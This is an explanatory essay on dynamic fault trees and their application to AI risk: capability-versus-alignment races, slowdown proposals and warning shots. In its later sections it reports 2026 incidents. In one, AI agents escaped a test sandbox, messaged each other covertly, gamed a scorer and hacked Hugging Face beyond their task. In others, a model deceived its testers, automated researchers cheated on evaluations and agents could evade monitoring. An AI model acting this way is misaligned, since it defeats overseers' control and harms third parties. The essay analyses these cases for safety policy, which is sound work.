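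Their method works backwards from the failure to find which combinations of remaining times can still lead to it, and in how many steps. They tested it on a tree in which four repairable parts have to fail in a specific order within 1,248 time units. A separate plain simulation of 318 million runs, which took 30 hours, had estimated the probability at about 5.2 in ten million. The table shows the results after 30 minutes, in units of one in ten million.

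| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 | ± 3.6 |
| Splitting without timing | 7.1 | ± 7.0 |
| Splitting with timing, ten steps back | 4.3 | ± 1.4 |
| Splitting with timing, 22 steps back | 11 | ± 4.6 |

The interval around the plain estimate includes zero. Looking ten steps back gave the narrowest interval, but looking 22 steps back took so much computing time that the interval missed the true value. Dengler and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test tree to suit the method, so these figures come from a favourable case.

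Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, add two improvements. The program can redraw the remaining time of a running clock, given how long it has already run, so a run does not have to start with the right combination of times. It can also abandon a run that can no longer reach the top event before the deadline. They tested 13 ways of scoring runs on the same tree, on a larger one with a top-event probability of about 2.2 in a hundred million, and on a queue. Redrawing helped most on the larger tree. They also prove that redrawing removes the timed score's advantage over the simpler one if every clock can take any value from zero upwards, as with exponential times.

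Such probabilities remain hard to estimate. On the larger tree, one of the timed scores, used without redrawing or early stopping, had a median relative error of 47 per cent after 20 minutes. Dengler and colleagues describe simulation as the default for large models with non-exponential times, but they have no theoretical guarantee yet of how much their improvements help.

### Current tools

The choice of program depends mainly on whether the model has repairs and non-exponential times. The table describes the versions in the studies above.

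| Program | Method | Failure times | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Markov chains for dynamic modules, BDDs for the static rest | Exponential | No |
| DFTCalc | Markov chain built one element at a time | Exponential, or stages | Through added elements |
| FIG | Simulation with splitting | Any continuous distribution | Yes |
| Modest Toolset | Simulation with timed splitting | Any continuous distribution | Yes |

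FIG, the program that Budde and colleagues used, draws a new failure time for a spare when it comes into use, as though the spare had not aged on standby. This makes no difference for exponential failure times, but it overstates the reliability of a spare that deteriorates while idle.

Galileo has been unavailable for more than a decade, but its text format is still a common way to write dynamic fault trees. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents a set of programs that convert trees combining attacks and faults into this format, so that Storm or a similar program can analyse them. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) generalises an alternative, the D2T2 framework, which Andrews and Tolo developed for trees whose basic events depend on one another.

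Programs that share a file format can give different results for the same tree, because they interpret some gates differently. Before moving a tree from one program to another, an analyst can run a small example with tied failures, such as the switch that draws its power from the grid. In that example, a result of 0.0175 means the program's PAND gate excludes ties, and 0.3935 means it counts them.

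## Dangerous capability before adequate alignment

A common argument about advanced AI has the same form as the building's tree. Developers may eventually build systems capable of causing a catastrophe, and researchers may find alignment methods good enough for such systems. According to the argument, the outcome depends on which happens first.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies would probably fail, but that people could still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen,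 2024) quotes Bostrom's passage and criticises it.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, who would reduce risk by changing the relative timing of technologies. They cite the preferential development of low-emission technologies as their precedent. They credit the concept to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* and name AI as one of the fields where it looks most promising.

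AI's place in the preferred order is unclear. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people build defences. If so, delaying AI would leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also finds that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, defends a country but may also make it more willing to strike first.

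Competition between developers can also affect whether dangerous capability comes before adequate alignment. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can improve their chances of finishing first by skimping on safety. In their model, more teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger.

### The race as a priority-OR gate

As with the flood and the barrier, the priority-OR gate is the right one here. It fails as soon as dangerous capability arrives before adequate alignment.

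Suppose dangerous capability arrives at a rate of 0.3 per year and adequate alignment at 0.1. These rates, like all the others in the AI examples below, are invented for illustration and are not forecasts. On average, capability then takes 3.3 years and alignment takes ten. With no time limit, the probability that capability comes first is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

Over five years, the choice of gate makes a large difference.

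| Model | What counts as the bad outcome | Probability within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-OR | Capability arrives before alignment | 64.8% |
| Static AND | By the end of year five, capability has arrived and alignment has not | 47.1% |
| Priority-AND | Both arrive, capability first | 17.7% |

The static version leaves out histories in which capability arrives in, say, year two and alignment in year four. By year five both events have occurred, just as they would have if alignment had come first. But a dangerous system existed without adequate alignment for two years. The PAND gate counts only these histories, which is why the last two rows add up to the first.

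Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a static tree for a "seed AI", a system that improves itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent. One condition in the tree is that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, but the tree does not specify by when. It gives the right answer if the condition means that they have failed by the time the seed AI takes off. If the condition means that they have failed by the end of the period under study, the tree repeats the error in the table. Barrett and Baum did not have to choose between these readings because they did not assign probabilities.

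### Whether the two events have dates

The calculation assumes that dangerous capability arrives on a particular day, but AI capabilities are uneven, and some may depend on real-world experience. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that systems such as self-driving cars must encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. On that view, capability would spread gradually from one field to the next.

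An analyst can still date a specific threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for example, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That event would be recognisable, even if people could argue about the exact week. Because the date depends on the threshold, a tree that covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons needs a separate event for each.

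Amodei's evidence also shows why capability matters separately from alignment. He discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He argues that equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage. If so, the agents' alignment was already inadequate, and they lacked only the capability to cause a catastrophe.

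Identifying when alignment becomes adequate is harder, because a method is adequate only for certain systems. A training method that keeps today's models honest may fail on their successors. Nielsen adds that building one system that respects human values does nothing to align the systems that other people build.

The gates assume that an event is permanent once it occurs, but alignment can be lost. Suppose researchers achieve adequate alignment at a rate of 0.1 per year, and changes in AI systems then make it inadequate again at the same rate. The chance that alignment is inadequate when capability arrives rises from 0.75 to 0.80. More importantly, no delay to capability could bring the risk below 0.5, because in the long run alignment would be adequate only half the time.

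The best reply is to define adequate alignment more narrowly, as having methods that work on the first system to cross the danger threshold. Alignment then has a definite state at the one moment that matters, when that system crosses the threshold. This definition doesn't settle how anyone could tell that the methods are adequate before testing them on that system, and the safety of later systems needs a separate calculation.

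### What each order leads to

Even if dangerous capability arrives before adequate alignment, containment or deterrence could still prevent a catastrophe. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone builds the seed AI, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, containment fails, and nothing deters it from acting.

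There may also be time to recover. Suppose that once capability has come first, catastrophe follows at a rate of 0.5 per year unless alignment arrives, still at 0.1. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.75 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.625

If catastrophe followed at a rate of only 0.1 per year, the result would be 0.375. The argument for order is strongest if a dangerous system would quickly do irreversible harm, and weaker if developers could run it under restrictions for years while they worked on alignment.

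A catastrophe can still happen if alignment arrives first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the view that everything depends on alignment and that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. Amodei lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control, and an AI that reliably does what its operator wants could make some kinds of misuse easier. Developers may also not use good alignment methods if they are expensive or slow, which is the concern in *Racing to the Precipice*.

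These objections reduce the importance of order without removing it. If p is the chance of catastrophe when capability comes first and q the chance when alignment does, the total is

0.75p + 0.25q

If, for example, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the total is 0.40. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad order to the good one lowers the total by p − q percentage points, or 0.4 points here. The claim about order depends on p being much larger than q, which is easier to defend than the claim that one order is fatal and the other safe.

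### Whether the two dates can move separately

Differential technological development also assumes that people can delay capability without delaying alignment by the same amount. In the race model, halving both rates leaves the probability at 0.75, because 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) is the same fraction. A general slowdown of AI research would postpone the bad outcome without making it less likely.

Delaying a dangerous capability can be enough for adequate alignment to come first, even if someone eventually builds the capability. Nielsen thinks the old objection that nobody can move the capability date, because someone will eventually build any feasible technology, is too dismissive of partial measures. He compares them to locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar, and thinks public opposition plausibly prevented or long delayed some nuclear technologies by making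 them more expensive. The harder problem is that AI research affects both the capability date and the alignment date, and this link has become stronger now that AI systems do some of the research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence on that link. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to fix in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

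For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They shared results and built on one another's code. They could not use benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

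On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated method, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was inflated by luck. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no clear difference. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150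 for a human.

In a test more relevant to the race, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

The study supports the idea that more capable AI can speed up alignment research, but "adequate alignment" in the race requires much more than that. The automated researchers worked on known failures that a benchmark could score. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an automated researcher trained more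 strongly to seek rewards might manipulate the evaluation itself.

Their most relevant warning is that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even if AI accelerates both, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and testing a fix would take many long runs.

AI assistance changes the probability that capability comes first only if it speeds up one rate more than the other. If it multiplies both rates by four, they become 1.2 and 0.4, and the probability stays at 0.75. If capability speeds up fourfold and alignment only twofold, the probability rises to 0.86. If alignment speeds up fourfold and capability twofold, it falls to 0.6. Chen and colleagues show that AI can increase the alignment rate, but they cannot show which of these cases applies because they did not measure how much the same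 models speed up capability research.

### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks this could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they used the time for alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

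The race model can test this claim. If capability cannot arrive for two more years while alignment research continues as before, the bad order now needs two things to happen. Alignment must fail to arrive during the two years, which has a probability of exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and capability must then win the race from there, which still has a probability of 0.75. Multiplying them gives

0.82 × 0.75 = 0.61

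The delay removes 18 per cent of the risk. A one-year delay lowers the risk to 0.68, a reduction of 9.5 per cent. Both reductions are useful but modest.

If alignment has a constant rate b, delaying dangerous capability by d years multiplies the risk by exp(−bd), whatever the capability rate. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in twenty should therefore agree on the percentage by which a delay reduces the risk, if they agree on b. A two-year delay halves the risk if b is about 0.35 per year, and a one-year delay halves it if b is about 0.69. In this model, Amodei's claim implies that the extra time would have at least a 50 per cent chance of producing adequate alignment.

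He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects a high rate now because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. This is a plausible reason for the rate to have risen, but it doesn't establish how high it is.

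Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI accelerates safety research.

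Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also modelled how much delay the specific proposals would cause. In his second essay, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a more capable model, during which the developer may not use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The first three rows of the table use Lifland's median estimates, which he describes as highly uncertain. The last two columns apply the formula using two invented alignment rates.

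| Measure | Delay to dangerous or very advanced capability | Risk removed if b = 0.1 | Risk removed if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Less than 0.1% | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 4 weeks | 0.8% | 3% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 3 to 4% | 11 to 15% |
| One-year delay | 1 year | 10% | 33% |
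| Two-year delay | 2 years | 18% | 55% |

At the higher rate, Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they have different targets. A two-year delay would remove more than half the risk, which fits "greatly reduce". But removing 90 per cent would take nearly six years at the higher rate and 23 at the lower. The table also shows that the waiting periods now under discussion would gain far less than a year or two.

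A constant rate may overstate the benefit of short delays, because it gives alignment the same chance of arriving in the first year of research as in any other. The essay *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each result depends on the last and extra staff cannot speed up the work. If alignment takes ten successive results, each needing a year's work on average, the average wait is still ten years, but capability comes first with probability 0.93. A two-year delay lowers that only to 0.87, which removes 6 per cent of the risk instead of the 18 per cent removed under a constant rate.

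Some critics want to stop capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough. Unlike any fixed delay, a stop that lasted until alignment arrived would enforce the order of alignment before dangerous capability, as a SEQ gate does. With an alignment rate of 0.1 per year, the stop would have to last ten years on average.

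If such a stop either held or failed at once, it would need only an 18 per cent chance of holding to match a guaranteed two-year delay. That comparison favours stopping, but it leaves out any harm from a failed attempt. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland agrees that other countries matter and concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement, because its lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary.

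The effect of one developer stopping alone depends on its share of the world's capability rate. If two developers each contribute 0.15 to the rate of 0.3 and one stops, the probability that capability comes first falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If ten developers contribute equally and one stops, the probability falls only to 0.73.

### Slowing down early or late

Amodei's comparison of 2023 with today implies that the alignment rate rises as models become more capable. A simple way to include this is to have capability pass through two stages. In the first, models are too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous systems. In the second, they are useful to study and can help with the research, but cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

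Suppose capability leaves each stage at a rate of 0.6 per year, so the average total is still 3.3 years. Alignment arrives at 0.1 per year in the first stage and 0.4 in the second. For the bad order, capability must get through both stages before alignment arrives:

[0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)] × [0.6/(0.6 + 0.4)] = 0.857 × 0.6 = 0.51

Halving the capability rate in either stage adds the same 1.7 years on average, but the effect on risk is different.

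| Slowdown | Chance of leaving stage one without alignment | Chance of leaving stage two without alignment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.51 |
| First stage at half speed | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.45 |
| Second stage at half speed | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.37 |
| Both at half speed | 0.750 | 0.429 | 0.32 |

The late slowdown removes more than twice as much risk as the early one because alignment is four times as likely to arrive in each month added to the second stage as in each month added to the first. The early slowdown also delays the models that would make alignment more likely to arrive.

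This result depends on several assumptions, including that the alignment rate rises *because* models have become more capable. If the rate stayed at 0.1 throughout, the risk would be 0.73 with no slowdown and 0.64 with a slowdown in either stage. The timing of the slowdown would also make no difference if the alignment rate rose on a fixed calendar date, for instance because a new generation of researchers finished training, since only the total time until dangerous capability would then matter.

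The model also assumes that capability does not accelerate in the second stage, which is doubtful. Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to accelerate the development of its successors. If the capability rate also rose fourfold, to 2.4, halving it in either stage would give the same risk, 0.64. If it rose further, halving it in the first stage would reduce the risk more.

This reversal applies only to slowdowns that cut speed by a given fraction. At a rate of 2.4, halving the speed of the second stage adds only five months, compared with 20 months for the first stage. A fixed one-year delay would still be more useful in the second stage, because its benefit depends only on the alignment rate during the delay.

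Early research might also improve later research. If the extra time in the first stage raised the second stage's alignment rate from 0.4 to more than about 0.63, the early slowdown would be better. This could happen if alignment requires long serial research, because theories or tools from the first stage would be ready when informative models arrived.

Finally, a late slowdown has to be possible. If developers wait for the second stage and then fail to slow down, the risk stays at 0.51. An early slowdown that is certain to happen lowers it to 0.45, so waiting is better only if the late attempt has more than a 44 per cent chance of success. The early reaction to Amodei's proposal gives little reason for confidence. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but President Trump rejected a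 slowdown. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Developers would also have to recognise the second stage before it ended. At the rates in the example, that stage lasts 20 months on average but has a 26 per cent chance of ending within six months.

A late slowdown works in this model because researchers can still use the most capable AI models for alignment while capability research waits. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period allows this because it rules out using a new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, but not using it for alignment research. Withholding the new model from all researchers would lose much of the advantage. If doing so halved the alignment rate in the second stage as well as the capability rate, the risk would remain at 0.51.

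## A warning shot before dangerous deployment

A late slowdown works only if developers recognise the danger in time, and a warning shot might convince them. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a protective response. If the response is complete before anyone deploys a dangerous system, it may prevent a catastrophe, but the same incident and response may achieve little if the deployment comes first.

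Definitions of "warning shot" vary. *What is a "warning shot"?* defines it as a dangerous event that sparks concern about advanced AI and may inspire strong measures, but notes that some people use the term for any AI-caused event that inspires concern. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Warning shot* distinguishes it from a warning sign, which could also be a very persuasive book. The entry also describes a "fire alarm" as a warning sign that makes it common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk.

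In a fault tree, a warning shot matters only if it lowers the chance of the top event. That takes four steps:

1. The incident occurs before the dangerous deployment.
2. Someone in a position to act notices it.
3. They understand what it implies about later systems as well as the one that failed.
4. They complete an effective response before the dangerous deployment.

Deployment here includes use inside the company that built the system, because a system can do harm before its release.

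### Protective events in a fault tree

A response to a warning shot is a protective event, meaning it lowers the chance of the top event if completed early enough. Like closing the flood barrier before the flood, it doesn't fit an ordinary static fault tree, because adding an event to such a tree never prevents the top event.

An analyst might try to solve this with a NOT gate, whose output is true as long as its input has not occurred:

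top event = dangerous system deployed AND NOT response complete

A response completed after the deployment makes this expression false again, as though nobody had deployed the system. The static AND gate in the race between capability and alignment has the same fault. Making "no response" a basic event doesn't help either, because a basic event starts out false and may become true, and "no response" does the reverse.

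The priority-OR gate, which fails if its first input occurs before its second, avoids both problems:

top event = dangerous system deployed POR response complete

A response that comes after the deployment cannot undo the gate's failure.

### The race between response and deployment

The response can't begin until a warning occurs, so the gate's second input has two stages, which a Markov chain can represent. Suppose, again with invented rates, that warnings occur at 0.5 per year, a response takes a year on average, and dangerous deployment occurs at 0.25 per year.

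| State | Possible moves, with yearly rates |
|---|---|
| No warning yet | Warning, which starts the response (0.5); dangerous deployment (0.25) |
| Response under way | Response complete (1); dangerous deployment (0.25) |
| Response complete | None |
| Dangerous deployment | None |

The warning comes before deployment with probability 0.5/0.75, or 0.67. After a warning, the response is complete before deployment with probability 1/1.25, or 0.8. Protection requires both, so deployment comes first with probability

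1 − (0.5/0.75) × (1/1.25) = 0.47

This total includes 0.33 for deployment without any warning and 0.13 for deployment while the response is under way. If the response takes four years on average, a rate of 0.25, the second figure rises to 0.33 and the total to 0.67.

The simple formula for a priority-OR gate would be slightly wrong here because it assumes that each input has a constant rate. A warning and a response together take three years on average, so treating them as one event with a constant rate of one third per year gives 0.43 instead of the correct 0.47.

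Over a limited period, the static alternatives do much worse.

| Model | Probability within five years |
|---|---|
| Static tree without the protective event | 71% |
| Markov chain, or priority-OR gate with a two-stage response | 45% |
| Static tree with a NOT gate, judged at the end of year five | 11% |

Leaving out the response counts every deployment as dangerous, while the NOT gate ignores any that a response followed within the five years.

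The chain can also show which improvement would help most.

| Change | Chance that deployment comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Response twice as fast | 0.41 |
| Warnings twice as frequent | 0.36 |
| Dangerous deployment at half the rate | 0.29 |

Halving the deployment rate has the same effect as doubling both of the other rates, because only the ratios between the three rates matter. A faster response has limited benefit. Even an instant response would leave a probability of 0.33, because it could not help if no warning came.

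Developers can allow more time for the response by pausing deployment after the warning while work on the response continues. In this model, a two-week pause reduces the chance that deployment comes first from 46.7 to 46.2 per cent. A one-year pause reduces it to 38 per cent, and a pause that lasts until the response is complete reduces it to 33 per cent.

Protection may also lapse, for instance if a new government drops a rule or a company stops paying for monitoring. The response then only delays the deployment of a dangerous system. In this model, the average wait before that deployment is four years with no response. If each response holds for two years on average and the process then starts again, the wait is 6.3 years. If each holds for ten years, it is 15.4 years.

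### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

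Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, but some of the tasks were impossible. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. Some of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on.

Two of the three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The overall picture is probably sound, since OpenAI's own account agrees with it, but the exact counts are less certain.

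OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and its timeline shows several smaller warning shots before it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

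In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also happened to erase the message board. By 8 July the tests had resumed, and the agents had set up a new board and regained internet access. They attacked Hugging Face over the following days. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead to an investigation until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

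These early warnings passed the first two of the four steps, at least in part, and failed at the third. Some staff had noticed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or how significant the communication was. They responded to a security flaw, but the agents' use of it was the larger problem.

OpenAI could also have detected the incident earlier. It already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. When it later ran the current version of the system on records of the incident, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the system would have worked at the time, because the company at fault ran the test in hindsight, using a monitor it had improved after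 studying the incident.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's own findings.

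### The responses and how long they lasted

OpenAI, other companies and the US government all responded within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a service used for training | Some training resumes under tighter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Training resumes and new monitoring rules remain |
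| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training resumes on 1 October, after 11 days |
| 29 September | News outlets report that OpenAI has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | In December, they agree dates for the first steps |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the July shutdown, which came the day after OpenAI's investigation began. OpenAI then announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It was responding both to the intrusion and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach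 "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber capability in its own safety framework. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

The monitoring rules will probably matter more than the pause did. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers. Having to keep supplying that computing makes the measure a real commitment, but also gives the company a reason to cut it later.

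The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape, communicate and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

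Outside reviewers have not confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the repairs.

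OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example from 2026 of a developer responding to a warning before deployment. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI understood the warning and never released the model to the public.

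The effect on the release schedule was short-lived, however. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, in November. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, but these filters don't address a model's tendency to deceive its testers. Cancelling GPT-6.1 therefore protected the public only if OpenAI also corrected that tendency in GPT-6.2.

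In response, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The controls should catch problems such as a model hacking into systems in unintended ways, as had just happened. But the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

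The accord may even have been a step back. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June, before the intrusion, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The law firm sees the accord as a move away from that, towards self-policing. In October the president set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the group is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account.

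Work on the accord was continuing in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines are for setting up the checks, so any results will come later.

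I would count the 2026 response as quick to start but still incomplete, with no known completion date. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its investigation started, and the accord came ten weeks after the company disclosed its role. Both came much sooner than the one-year average in the worked example. But a response is complete only when it would stop a dangerous deployment. The September escape shows that the August measures were not enough to do that, and the accord gives nobody the power to block a release.

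The year also provides little evidence about how often warnings occur. If only the Hugging Face intrusion counts, there was one warning in the year, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for a constant rate is about 0.03 to 5.6 per year. With the other two rates from the example, the chance that deployment comes first could be anything from 0.23 to 0.93.

### Three Mile Island

Nuclear power has a longer record of warnings and responses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The incident did little harm because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recognised that the same mistake could cause a serious accident under other conditions, and urged the company to send operators clear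 instructions.

The instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and this time part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described the engineer's unheeded memorandum in its report. In terms of the four steps, the 1977 incident occurred, and someone noticed and understood it, but a simple response was still incomplete 18 months later.

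The second accident had a much greater effect, although it released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused the licensing of new plants and in 1980 adopted an action plan that changed operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons among them.

This history supports both sides of the argument about AI, because a visible accident produced lasting reform but a less visible one with the same cause did not. Two differences make the comparison less encouraging for AI. The nuclear regulator could order changes and withhold licences, whereas companies can leave the 2026 accord without penalty. Reactors also stay in service for decades, so instructions written in 1980 still applied to the same machines years later. OpenAI cancelled one version of Astra and released the next within about two months, so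 a response designed for one model may be out of date before it is complete.

### Whether incidents lead to action

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a visible failure can help by changing which concerns seem reasonable, making policymakers and the public more receptive to arguments they had dismissed as abstract. The events of 2026 partly support this. An administration that preferred to leave AI companies alone still asked them to accept outside auditors, and OpenAI delayed its research at considerable cost.

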